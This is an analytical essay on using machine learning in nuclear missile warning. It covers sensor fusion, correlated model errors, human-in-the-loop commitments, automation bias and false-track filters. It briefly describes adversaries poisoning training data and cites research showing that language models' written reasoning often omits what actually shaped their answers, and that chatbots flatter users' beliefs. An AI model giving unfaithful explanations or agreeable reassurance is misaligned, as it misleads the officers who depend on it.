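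A learned program may also do badly in conditions unlike its training data. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people with image-recognition models on distorted pictures. The models did much worse on some kinds of distortion than on others, while people's accuracy varied less. A new type of rocket, a new satellite or an unusual angle of sunlight could cause a similar problem in missile warning, although warning data differ from distorted pictures. A new learned system would have as little exposure to rare conditions as the Soviet satellite system had in 1983.

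An enemy could create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Hays warns that adversaries might poison training data by planting false examples in it, or manipulate the data streams that allies share. This could hide a real attack or cause a false alarm. Adding scores together makes a false alarm easier to cause. In the earlier example, an enemy who could push the satellite's score to 6 would produce the total of a typical attack without touching the radar. If the system required two separate verdicts, the enemy would have to fool both sensors.

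The confidence score can also mislead officers. A program is well calibrated if, for example, about 95 per cent of the alerts it scores at 95 per cent are real. If developers train a program on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, a score of 99 per cent means, within that training set, that the data fit an attack 99 times better than a harmless event. If the real prior odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000,000, the odds after the alert are 99 to 1,000,000, or a probability of about 0.01 per cent.

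Developers can correct for this with simple arithmetic, but someone has to choose the prior probability. That choice is partly a political judgement about how likely another government is to attack, and an officer who sees only the final score can't tell what figure the developers used.

Poor calibration is common in current models, at least in other fields. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three language models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The average gap between the models' stated probabilities and the actual frequencies ranged from about 8 to 15 percentage points, and all three overestimated how often events would happen. These were general-purpose models, two of them from 2024, so the size of the gap cannot be used to estimate a missile-warning system's error. Spiro could measure the gap only because the answers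 were known, whereas nobody has outcomes against which to check high scores on real nuclear attacks.

### When separate programs make the same mistake

Recent studies give reasons to doubt that a government could restore independence just by buying programs from different companies and comparing their answers.

In the largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used two public sets of results, one with 71 language models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models answering 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the smaller group this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger group it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.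 Models from the same company agreed more, but the more accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The measure also has limited relevance to an alarm, because two programs that are both wrong must agree when the only answers are "attack" and "no attack". For an alarm, it is more important to know whether the programs go wrong on the same events.

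*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right 75 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But when models in the study were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

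Spiro also found that the three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. He compared this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. His measure probably exaggerates the models' shared faults, because it subtracts the same outcome from each forecast. If one forecaster answered 60 per cent to every question and another always answered 70 per cent, their errors would be perfectly correlated, even though neither had predicted anything.

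The same result can therefore come from similar programs or from difficult data. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, separated these causes better than most. They trained five designs of neural network on one collection of skin images and found that all five misclassified many more of the same images than chance would explain. Six experienced dermatologists then examined 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the recorded diagnoses was 0.61 for the images the networks had classified correctly and 0.08 for those they had misclassified. Some images were blurred or of poor quality, so part of the shared error came from the images themselves.

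In all these studies the programs received the same questions or images, whereas a satellite and a radar collect different data. The results therefore apply most directly to two programs that analyse the same satellite feed or the same merged stream, where a second company's program could make the same mistake as the first. They are much weaker evidence about a program that receives only infrared data and another that receives only radar data, because a blurred infrared image does not degrade the radar data.

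Different sensors can still share errors through their software. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how radar and lidar may both miss a stationary object because the algorithms for each sometimes struggle to separate still objects from the background. The paper gives no error rate, but using sensors that work on different physical principles would not remove this cause of error. In missile warning, two programs trained on the same simulator could learn the same wrong pattern for an attack.

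People may check software more independently than another program would. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image-recognition models, measured how often models and people got the same images right or wrong, beyond what chance would produce. The scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, where 1 would mean they always succeeded and failed together. This supports letting people examine the data themselves, although the dermatologists' results show that people can fail on the same cases as software. An officer who sees only the merged score can't provide this check.

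### Designing fusion to keep the streams apart

Defenders of fusion can answer that none of this is inevitable, because designers can model the dependence between sensors and keep each stream visible. In the cued-radar example, the repair is short. Instead of multiplying two ordinary false-alarm rates, the software would use the radar's rate after a satellite alarm:

P(both alarms | no attack) = 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

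With that figure, it would correctly report about 2 per cent. Engineers could also measure the 0.05, because satellites detect harmless launches in every shift and each launch shows how the radar behaves after a cue.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends Bayesian networks for larger versions of this problem. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Designers could include a shared cause, such as a faulty clock that affects both sensors, so that two alarms with that cause would not count as independent evidence.

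Designers can also keep the streams visible. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026) describes a design for driverless cars in which separate programs for camera, lidar and radar each output structured facts about what they have detected. The radar program, for example, groups nearby echoes and outputs each group's position and speed. Fixed rules then match and merge these facts. A warning system built this way could show an officer the separate satellite and radar results beside the merged assessment, and could mark the radar result as coming from a cued search.

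*Beyond Confidence* (2025) proposes perception software that estimates its own uncertainty and abstains when it is too unsure. That could stop a doubtful score from looking like a firm one. However, the software uses conformal prediction, which sets its limits from past examples, and the usual guarantees apply only if new data resemble those examples. It would therefore be least dependable in a surprise attack or a new kind of false alarm.

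The reply is right that fusion need not destroy independent confirmation. A well-designed system could improve on the Cold War arrangements by warning officers that two reports came from one source. But designers can model only the shared causes they know about, and the most dangerous ones may be too rare to measure. In the earlier two-sensor calculation, a shared cause that occurred once in 10,000 cases made a double alarm nearly worthless in quiet times. If nobody had thought of that cause, the software would report the higher probability with no sign of the error. Officers with separate streams have some protection, because they can notice that one sensor contradicts another even without knowing why.

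## Whether a human in the loop can still reject a false alarm

A contradiction between two sensors helps only if someone has the job of looking for it, the separate data that would reveal it, and the authority to act on it. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop in its nuclear decisions, and has made a narrower promise jointly with China. Whether these promises protect against a false alarm depends on what the human's job is.

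A human in the loop must approve a step before the system takes it, while a human on the loop supervises and can stop a step the system would otherwise take. Both terms are vague unless the step is specified. A person may approve a launch, as the president does, or interpret a warning, as NORAD's officers do when they decide how much confidence to place in a report. A person may also only watch software classify events and send out its results, stepping in if something looks wrong.

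A president can refuse to launch but has almost no data to check the alarm against. An interpreter has that data, and the alarm goes no further until they have assessed it. With a supervisor, the alarm goes through even if they are distracted or unsure. Petrov's role was closer to a supervisor's, since he could contradict the computer's alert but apparently could not hold it back.

### What the official commitments cover

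The broadest promise is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out American nuclear policy under President Biden. It commits the United States to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to begin or end nuclear use. This covers warning because informing a president during an alarm means telling them whether missiles are coming. General Cotton repeated the promise for STRATCOM in 2025.

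Summaries of the promise often leave out the part about informing decisions. In a Foreign Affairs essay, which Dnes.bg published in Bulgarian as *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, Erin Dumbacher describes the promise as covering decisions to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. She then asks governments to make sure that people also control early warning, although the United States had already promised something close to that on paper.

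The other commitments are narrower. In November 2024 Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not mention warning. Messmer proposes extending that agreement to all nuclear-armed states, but it would still be about launch decisions. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 protects the "positive human actions" needed to carry out a president's decision. It also covers the validation of communications from command authorities, which concerns orders to the forces rather than warnings from sensors.

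| Commitment | What people must control | Does it reach warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638, US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | No |
| STRATCOM's wording, 2025 | Same as the 2022 review | Yes |

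Commentators in 2026 still treated the statement with China as the main international step. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) called it "a valuable first step" that left much to do. ChinaTalk's hosts presented it as "only the starting point" in *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with Pranay Vaddi, who had handled arms control at the White House under Biden. The larger change in 2026 was the growing pressure to use AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to remove barriers to AI across the Pentagon and give its tools to about 3 million military and civilian staff.

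Even the broader American wording sets no condition on what the human must be able to see. To keep the promise in a way that would have helped in 1979, STRATCOM would also have to specify which data the officer sees, how long they have and whether they may reject the result.

### An officer with only a score

Critics of fused warning make the stronger claim that a person who sees only the merged result cannot reject a false alarm the way Cold War watch officers did. Those officers mostly did it by finding that two pieces of information did not fit together, and a single score leaves a person nothing to compare.

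Suppose a program reports a 95 per cent probability of attack and shows nothing else. The officer cannot tell the real alarms from the false ones. If the officer rejects three in ten on a feeling unrelated to the truth, those rejections will include three in ten of the false alarms and three in ten of the real ones. The alarms that the officer passes on are no more likely to be real than before. Engineers would do better to raise the program's threshold, which at least discards the weakest alarms first.

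An officer who can also see a separate radar result has more evidence for judging whether an alarm is false. In the earlier two-sensor example, a radar alarm multiplied the odds of an attack by 990.

Officers have information besides the warning system's score, such as whether two governments are in a crisis, whether a neighbour has announced a rocket launch and whether engineers updated the software last week. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that people are needed most for interpreting this kind of context. AI may be good at detecting launches, it argues, but may lack the understanding of politics and military affairs needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

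The objection is right, but it has limits. If the developers have already raised the program's prior probability of an attack because of a crisis, an officer who becomes more confident in an alarm for the same reason counts the crisis twice. The context can also be false. Dumbacher warns that a faked video could persuade a leader that an enemy is about to strike, and the same video could reach a warning officer. Above all, the political situation is the same for every alarm on a given night. An officer can use it to judge that an attack would be surprising, but during a crisis cannot use it to distinguish a false alarm from a real one.

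How much the officer can do therefore depends on the display. An officer who sees the number of missiles and their paths can at least ask, as Petrov did, whether anyone would attack that way, but a percentage alone doesn't give the officer enough information to answer that question.

### Automation bias

Separate data help only if officers use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead an officer to accept a false alarm although the radar screen is blank, or to overlook a real track because the software has not flagged it.

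A small amount of this bias can destroy most of the value of a human check. Suppose an officer accepts a share b of the program's alarms without looking at the radar, and otherwise confirms an alarm only when the radar detects missiles. With the radar's rates from the two-sensor example, the officer's confirmation then multiplies the odds of an attack by

(b + (1 − b) × 0.99) / (b + (1 − b) × 0.001)

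| Share of alarms accepted without checking | How much confirmation multiplies the odds |
|---|---|
| None | 990 |
| 1% | 90 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 5 |

Even if an officer looks at the radar 19 times out of 20, their confirmation is worth only about a fiftieth of what it would be if they always looked. This calculation assumes that lapses are equally common for false and real alarms. The loss is smaller if officers look harder when something seems odd.

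The best-known experiment on automation bias in a military task is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered many of them advice from a human or an AI system and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it, while those who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it too readily. This tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public who faced no risk, so the study can't show how often trained officers would defer too readily. But it suggests that a brief introduction to AI might make a cautious person too trusting.

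*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

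That last finding transfers poorly to nuclear warning, though defenders of full automation could cite it. Nobody knows whether officers or software are better at recognising a nuclear attack, because neither has been tested against a real one. The experiments also mostly scored overall accuracy, which counts every error about the same. A government might accept an officer who took longer to dismiss ten harmless events if the officer also caught one false report of a massive attack.

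Newer experiments mostly concern chatbots. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant, and secretly controlled whether its answers were right. In their first study, access to correct answers raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and access to wrong ones lowered it by about 15. The pattern persisted in a later study with a time limit. Puzzles are very different from radar tracks, but the result is relevant to an officer with a faulty alarm because the wrong answers made people less accurate than they would have been with no assistant.

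Research closer to nuclear command is harder to quantify. The European Leadership Network (2026) ran a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with uncertain reports and AI-assisted inputs. They then reflected on how group dynamics and machine outputs shaped their judgement. Such an exercise may reveal problems that a puzzle would miss, but participants' reflections don't show how often people reject false alarms.

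### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN disclosed a military case in which people had accepted a false conclusion from a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated that spring, during the American war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

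Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts how an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo, and called off the operation.

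CNN relied on unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The military commands that reporters contacted did not immediately comment. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. The basic sequence of events is better supported, since four sources described the preparations.

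Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That seems fair for the analyst, but the commanders made a different mistake. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report looked like any other and commanders treated it as accurate. If they did not know that a machine had reached the conclusion, they were trusting a colleague and a familiar format. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless someone had also labelled the report as relying on AI.

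Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, made a similar point to Keating. She said bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, but AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. The chatbot combined open and secret material into one conclusion, and commanders could not see how little evidence supported it. A merged missile-warning score could hide weak evidence in the same way.

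The case supports human checking but also shows its weakness. People were in the loop at every stage, and most of them let the error through, but some caught it. They could do so because the ship was moving slowly and someone could go back to the original report before anyone boarded. A missile alarm would have given them only a few minutes. They also did not follow a standard procedure that another command could copy, since officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how the military verifies AI-generated information. A source quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire in AI-assisted targeting.

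### Extended meaningful human control

Lawyers and ethicists who write about autonomous weapons use "meaningful human control" for control that goes beyond pressing a button. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the idea to decision support, where a person formally decides but depends on a machine's account of the situation. On their standard, people must be in a position to do four things:

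- assess whether what the system claims to have perceived is true
- form a well-informed judgement about its recommendations
- work out the likely effects of acting on them
- filter or reject its information and advice

Extended meaningful human control fills much of the gap in the official wording. STRATCOM's promise requires a person to be present for an action, while this standard requires that person to be able to act as a fail-safe by catching errors the system would miss. An officer who sees only a score would not meet the standard, even though the officer's presence would satisfy STRATCOM's promise.

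Amoroso and colleagues also dispute the most common argument for AI in nuclear warning, which is that faster processing gives leaders more time. They give three reasons why officers would have to spend the saved time checking the result. Officers can't tell from a high accuracy rate in tests whether a particular alarm is one of the rare errors. Machine-learning programs sometimes make mistakes that no person would. Officers may also need to understand why a program reached its answer, which is slow when its workings are opaque.

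Suppose software cuts the warning teams' assessment from three minutes to one, but officers then need two and a half minutes to check it. The process now takes half a minute longer. But Cold War officers checked their displays too, so some of that checking isn't new. The argument succeeds only if checking the program takes enough longer than checking the old display to use up all the time saved. That is plausible if officers have to reconstruct how the program reached its assessment, but less so if they only compare two visible sensor streams. Amoroso and colleagues give no timings for either kind of check.

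Their other example is the war in Gaza, where the time pressure came from commanders rather than a missile's flight time. Israeli sources told +972 Magazine that AI had raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that commanders judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source said people often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Lavender system, which marked people as targets, was reportedly wrong about 10 per cent of the time. These are allegations from anonymous sources, but they describe how a human in the loop can become a formality without anyone changing the rules. In nuclear warning, people already have little time to check an alarm, and an ambitious schedule could leave them even less.

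Officers may also avoid rejecting a warning to protect themselves from blame. Amoroso and colleagues point out that officers take the blame if they wrongly override the system, but can blame the machine if they follow it. Permission to reject a warning will have little effect if officers' careers depend on never using it.

Slovic and Lin (2026) focus on the leader rather than the warning officer. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they argue that current AI could lead to nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports some evidence of these blind spots without AI. In its survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose.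 The respondents were members of the public, not leaders, and the experiments measured support for a strike rather than belief in an alarm. But a leader who has come to accept a strike may question the warning less.

Keeping sensor streams separate can overload warning officers. Developers merge data partly because people cannot follow hundreds of feeds at once, and an officer who sees every feed might miss an important contradiction. The sensible compromise is to show officers a few independent results and highlight any conflict between them. The president could receive a shorter summary, provided it includes any such conflict, which is the best reason to doubt the warning.

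### Asking a program for its reasons

When Cold War officers telephoned a radar crew to ask what it was detecting, the crew had data that had not passed through the faulty display. A learned program can come with a written explanation, and a language model can answer questions about its conclusion, but a model's account of its own alarm usually draws on the same data that produced the alarm, so it usually can't replace that call.

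A model's explanation helps an officer reject a false alarm only if it would look different when the alarm is false. If a model had received the simulated attack data of November 1979, its explanation could have cited more than 200 missiles on plausible paths. That would have matched the data, even though no missiles existed. If convincing explanations accompany false alarms as often as real ones, reading one should not change the officer's estimate of how likely the attack is to be real.

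An AI model's stated reasons may not be the ones that shaped its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked for cases where a model had used them. In those cases, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old and newer ones may do better, but an officer in an emergency could not tell a faithful explanation from an invented one.

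Further questions can make things worse. Defense One describes Princeton research that found chatbots' agreeable manner gives users false confidence and reinforces what they already believe. A frightened officer who asks leading questions might get a more frightening answer, while a complacent one might get reassurance. Radar crews can be wrong too, and some were confident when they misidentified falling space objects, but an officer's tone on the telephone doesn't change what is on the radar screen.

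Explanations are more useful when they direct an officer to evidence outside the program. An officer who reads "High confidence of attack, based on satellite data alone, radar not yet in view" knows which evidence is missing and when it should arrive. Officers could also run the engineers' blanking test themselves, by having the program recalculate its score without one sensor's data. The result would show which sensor the score depended on, but they would need the radar crew or another source of data to find out whether that sensor was right.

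### Training, dissent and delay

Those who want to keep people in the loop usually propose training first. Amoroso and colleagues want training to produce "reflective skepticism", not just familiarity with procedures, and *AI In The Line Of Fire* lists training among its safeguards for nuclear decisions, along with transparency and "trusted tenets". Neither work tests whether such training helps people reject false alarms. Horowitz and Kahn's results give some support for deep training and some reason to worry about shallow training, but the evidence is indirect because they compared people who already differed in experience and did not train anyone.

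STRATCOM could measure the effect by inserting false alarms into exercises, some supported by a high score from the software, and recording how often officers rejected them. By the rule used earlier for software, a manageable 300 independent drills without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that officers accept fewer than 1 per cent of such alarms. The drills would also have to include realistic attacks, or officers could get a perfect record by rejecting everything. Officers might also behave differently when they know no real missiles could be coming.

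Another proposal is forced disagreement, in which one officer is assigned to argue that the alarm is false. This would give a junior officer permission to object and some protection from blame, since objecting would be part of the job. It would also address a problem from June 1980, when the checklists did not let officers declare that they distrusted the system. But an officer told to disagree will do so whether or not the attack is real, so the disagreement carries no information by itself. It becomes useful when the officer has different data or can call someone who does. A second AI program assigned to argue against the first would have the same limitation if both used the same merged stream.

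Delaying the software's score has better experimental support. Officers would look at the separate sensor results and record their own view before seeing the score, so that it could not anchor their judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested related designs in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did, but they did not eliminate it. People also liked the more effective designs less, so a command might be tempted to switch them off.

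In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, too, people gave their own answer before receiving advice, and some still deferred to it too much. Delaying the software's advice therefore lets an officer form an independent view but doesn't guarantee that they will keep it. A command could preserve that view by sending it up the chain with the software's score, so that an officer who later changed their mind could not erase the disagreement.

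A 30-second delay would take up a sixth of the three minutes that warning teams have on Blair's schedule, but it need not delay every response to a real attack. The software could alert bomber crews at once, since starting engines is reversible, and withhold its score only from the officers who must judge whether the attack is real. Those officers would still need evidence to examine during the delay. If it ended before radar could report on the missile, they would have time to think but only satellite data to work with.

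## Machine learning as an extra check on false alarms

Delaying a program's score guards against officers trusting software too much. Supporters of AI in nuclear warning worry more that an old machine will raise a false alarm and people will fail to catch it. They draw on the same Cold War cases as their critics.

Faulty machines caused most of those alarms, and officers mostly caught the errors by comparing one piece of data with another. Software could make such comparisons in under a second and equally well at any hour, including four in the morning, when the Mount Hebo call came. There is no evidence that a tired officer accepted one of these alarms, but Petrov doubted that his colleagues would have rejected the alarm he did, and a program could run the same check whoever was on duty.

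This argument only requires the software to catch some false alarms that a particular crew would have passed on, without adding too many errors of its own. The software's judgement doesn't have to be better than Petrov's.

Several writers and former officials accept the general case for using AI in early warning. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* holds that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, if governments implement it properly. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, summarise the hope that more accurate and timely warning would give leaders time to consider a response. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk that AI would be "hugely beneficial" to early warning. But early warning already relies heavily on automation. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation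 has played a part in near-accidents, so a new program would have to catch the older programs' mistakes without repeating them.

### An adviser that looks for reasons to doubt

Sankaran made the most ambitious proposal, an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alert was false and present the case for restraint. Developers would train it on past false alerts, and it would examine more than the technical data. A RAND report had suggested that AI might one day act as a "trusted advisor" in nuclear command, and Sankaran asked what advice it should give. He expected AI to add little speed to a warning system that was already highly automated, and he thought that leaders had a greater need for help with the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

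Sankaran left the design open. One version could work in four steps:

1. The program receives an alert and lists harmless explanations, such as reflected sunlight, a research rocket or a simulation on a live display.
2. For each explanation, and for a real attack, it works out what the sensors and other records should show.
3. It compares these predictions with the data.
4. It reports any harmless explanation that fits better than an attack, and names the evidence that would settle the question.

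In November 1979, such a program could have reported that working satellites had detected no missiles, although an attack by 200 missiles should have produced many detections.

Sankaran bases the adviser on Petrov and on Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force general. During Able Archer, the NATO nuclear exercise of November 1983, Perroots recommended against raising American readiness, although parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. A presidential advisory board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". The two cases would need different software. Petrov had a false report of missiles, which other data could contradict. A program that looked for false data would not have helped Perroots, because he had evidence of real Soviet preparations and had to judge how to respond to them.

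The training set would also be small. About a dozen false alarms from 1978 to 1995 are well documented, and most had different causes. American military logs should contain many lesser ones that went no further than a first-level conference. Even so, a program trained on past causes might not recognise a new one. The four-step design partly protects against this, because it can report that the data don't fit an attack even when they don't fit any harmless explanation on its list.

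### Software that removes false tracks

A false-track filter is less ambitious and much closer to use. A track is a series of detections that software has linked as one moving object. Sodders (2023) reports in the Space Systems Command article *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that the American workload is more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply only five or six real events a month. Hayes cites 6 to 20 missiles in a single shift, so the two sources are probably counting different things.

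A Space Systems Command team won an internal competition in 2022 with a plan to apply machine learning to the problem, and Northrop Grumman developed the software. It classifies each track as real or false using dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. According to Sodders, a study of more than 100,000 tracks showed that the software could cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page gives 70 per cent and doesn't explain the difference.

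The claim about real events is weaker than it sounds. If the study had the same mix of tracks as the crews' daily work, only about 83 of its 100,000 tracks were real. If the filter kept all 83, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that it discards fewer than 3.6 per cent of real tracks. The developers may have included many more real tracks, but the Space Force article gives no number.

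Accounts also differ on what happens to a doubtful track. Sodders describes a filter that reduces the number of false events operators see. John Stengel of Northrop told C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, that the system would present a doubtful track to the operator "to make sure and make that decision". Software that hides doubtful tracks can conceal a missile by mistake, whereas if it only labels them, the operator can correct the mistake but still has to look at every track.

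Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the Space Force planned to start using the filter in 2025, in the ground stations of its SBIRS infrared satellites. There appears to be no public announcement that it did. In September 2025 a warning squadron in Colorado accepted new processing software called FORGE, but Space Operations Command's announcement did not mention the filter. Agahi, who argued for machine checks in 2026, still described the filter as something Northrop was developing in 2024. Engineers may have built it into FORGE, used it briefly or dropped it.

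FORGE does use machine learning, but its developer, SciTec, emphasises greater sensitivity rather than fewer false alarms. SciTec (2025) says that AI "throughout the stack" is making the system much more sensitive, so that crews can detect more threats, including stealthier ones, and detect them sooner. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so greater sensitivity can work against the filter's purpose. SciTec is describing its own product, but its claims suggest that the Space Force wants machine learning to find faint missiles at least as much as to reject false alarms.

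### Known launches and failing sensors

Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known launches from the same place. A signature is the pattern of heat from a missile's engines, which brightens, moves and changes as one stage burns out and the next ignites. A flash of sunlight on cloud is unlikely to follow the same pattern. If the data don't match any missile the country keeps at that site, crews have a reason to doubt the alarm. But a match only confirms that there is a missile, which could be on a test flight, and a mismatch could mean the enemy has fired a new type.

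They also suggest looking for patterns of error that reveal a faulty sensor. Engineers would train a program on the system's normal readings, and it would then flag unusual ones, such as those from a detector that suddenly produces far more noise than its neighbours. Agahi supports both ideas and notes that technical failures caused several nuclear false alarms. This is true, but in the best-known cases the sensors themselves were working.

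| Proposal | An alarm it might have caught | An alarm it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint adviser with separate sensor data | November 1979, when the sensors had detected nothing | The Norwegian rocket of 1995, unless someone had entered Norway's notice |
| False-track filter | Petrov's alarm in 1983, if the training data included similar reflections | June 1980, when a chip corrupted messages after the sensor data had been analysed |
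| Signature comparison | Petrov's alarm, because reflections don't burn like a missile | November 1979, because the simulation bypassed the satellites |
| Sensor-fault detection | The computer error at the PARCS radar in June 1978 | Petrov's alarm, because his equipment passed its tests |

Catching some of these false alarms wouldn't require machine learning. NORAD didn't need it for the display of outgoing messages it installed after June 1980. Machine learning has a clearer advantage in a case like Petrov's, where engineers would struggle to write a rule for every way sunlight can reflect off clouds.

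### What a filter gains and costs

Suppose a warning system receives 1,000 false signals a year, and a filter removes 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the signals from attacking missiles. Officers then have 100 false signals to reject instead of 1,000. A signal from an attacking missile passes the filter with probability 0.99 and a false one with probability 0.10, so for any signal that gets through:

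Odds of attack after the filter = odds before × (0.99 / 0.10) = odds before × 9.9

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| False signals reaching officers each year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Signals from attacking missiles that reach officers | 100% | 99% |
| Probability that a signal is an attack, if the odds were 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Probability that a signal is an attack, if the odds were 1 to 10 | 9% | 50% |
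| False signals per officer each year, with 50 officers | 20 | 2 |

In a large attack, the 1 per cent loss could be trivial or disastrous, depending on whether the filter's errors are independent. If they are, the filter removes about two tracks from a 200-missile attack and officers still receive about 198. If the errors share a cause, such as a new engine whose plume resembles glare, there could be a 1 per cent chance of losing all 200. A single missile fired to blind the radars before a larger attack has a 1 per cent chance of being filtered out in either case. Like any higher threshold, the filter reduces false alarms but causes some attacks to be missed.

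A signal that passes the filter deserves more weight only if it resembles the false signals that the filter usually removes. If a new kind of reflection gets through every time, passing the filter is no evidence against that explanation, but officers may still believe the signal is 9.9 times as likely to be real as before. Petrov's alert was false in this way, and it had passed every check. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may create "false confidence" in the information that leaders receive.

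Officers also lose practice, and the false signals they still see are the most convincing ones. Suppose that without the filter they wrongly accept 0.1 per cent of the 900 easy signals and 2 per cent of the 100 hard ones, passing on about 2.9 false alarms a year. Filtering out the easy signals cuts this to 2. But if officers who now each see two false signals a year instead of 20 start accepting 3 per cent of the hard ones, they pass on 3, slightly more than without the filter.

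CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists this loss of skill among the ways AI could increase nuclear risk, but nobody has published a measurement of it in warning crews. A Space Force profile, DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, suggests that practised people can still add something. It says one junior operator beat an automated missile-reporting task "100% of the time", but the profile is publicity and doesn't describe the task or how often she tried it.

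Commanders could restore some of the officers' lost practice by giving them archived false signals to reject. This training would have to run on separate equipment, because simulated data on a live display caused the false alarm of November 1979.

Governments should also test the filter and its crew together. An article in War on the Rocks recommends this kind of approach, borrowed from the regulation of civil nuclear power. Governments would estimate how likely an accidental launch is with a particular mix of AI and other systems, and keep that likelihood below a set limit. This is better than assuming that a person in the loop makes a system safe. But a limit on accidental launches alone would favour a filter that discarded every warning, so governments would also need a limit on missed attacks.

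### Objections to machine checks

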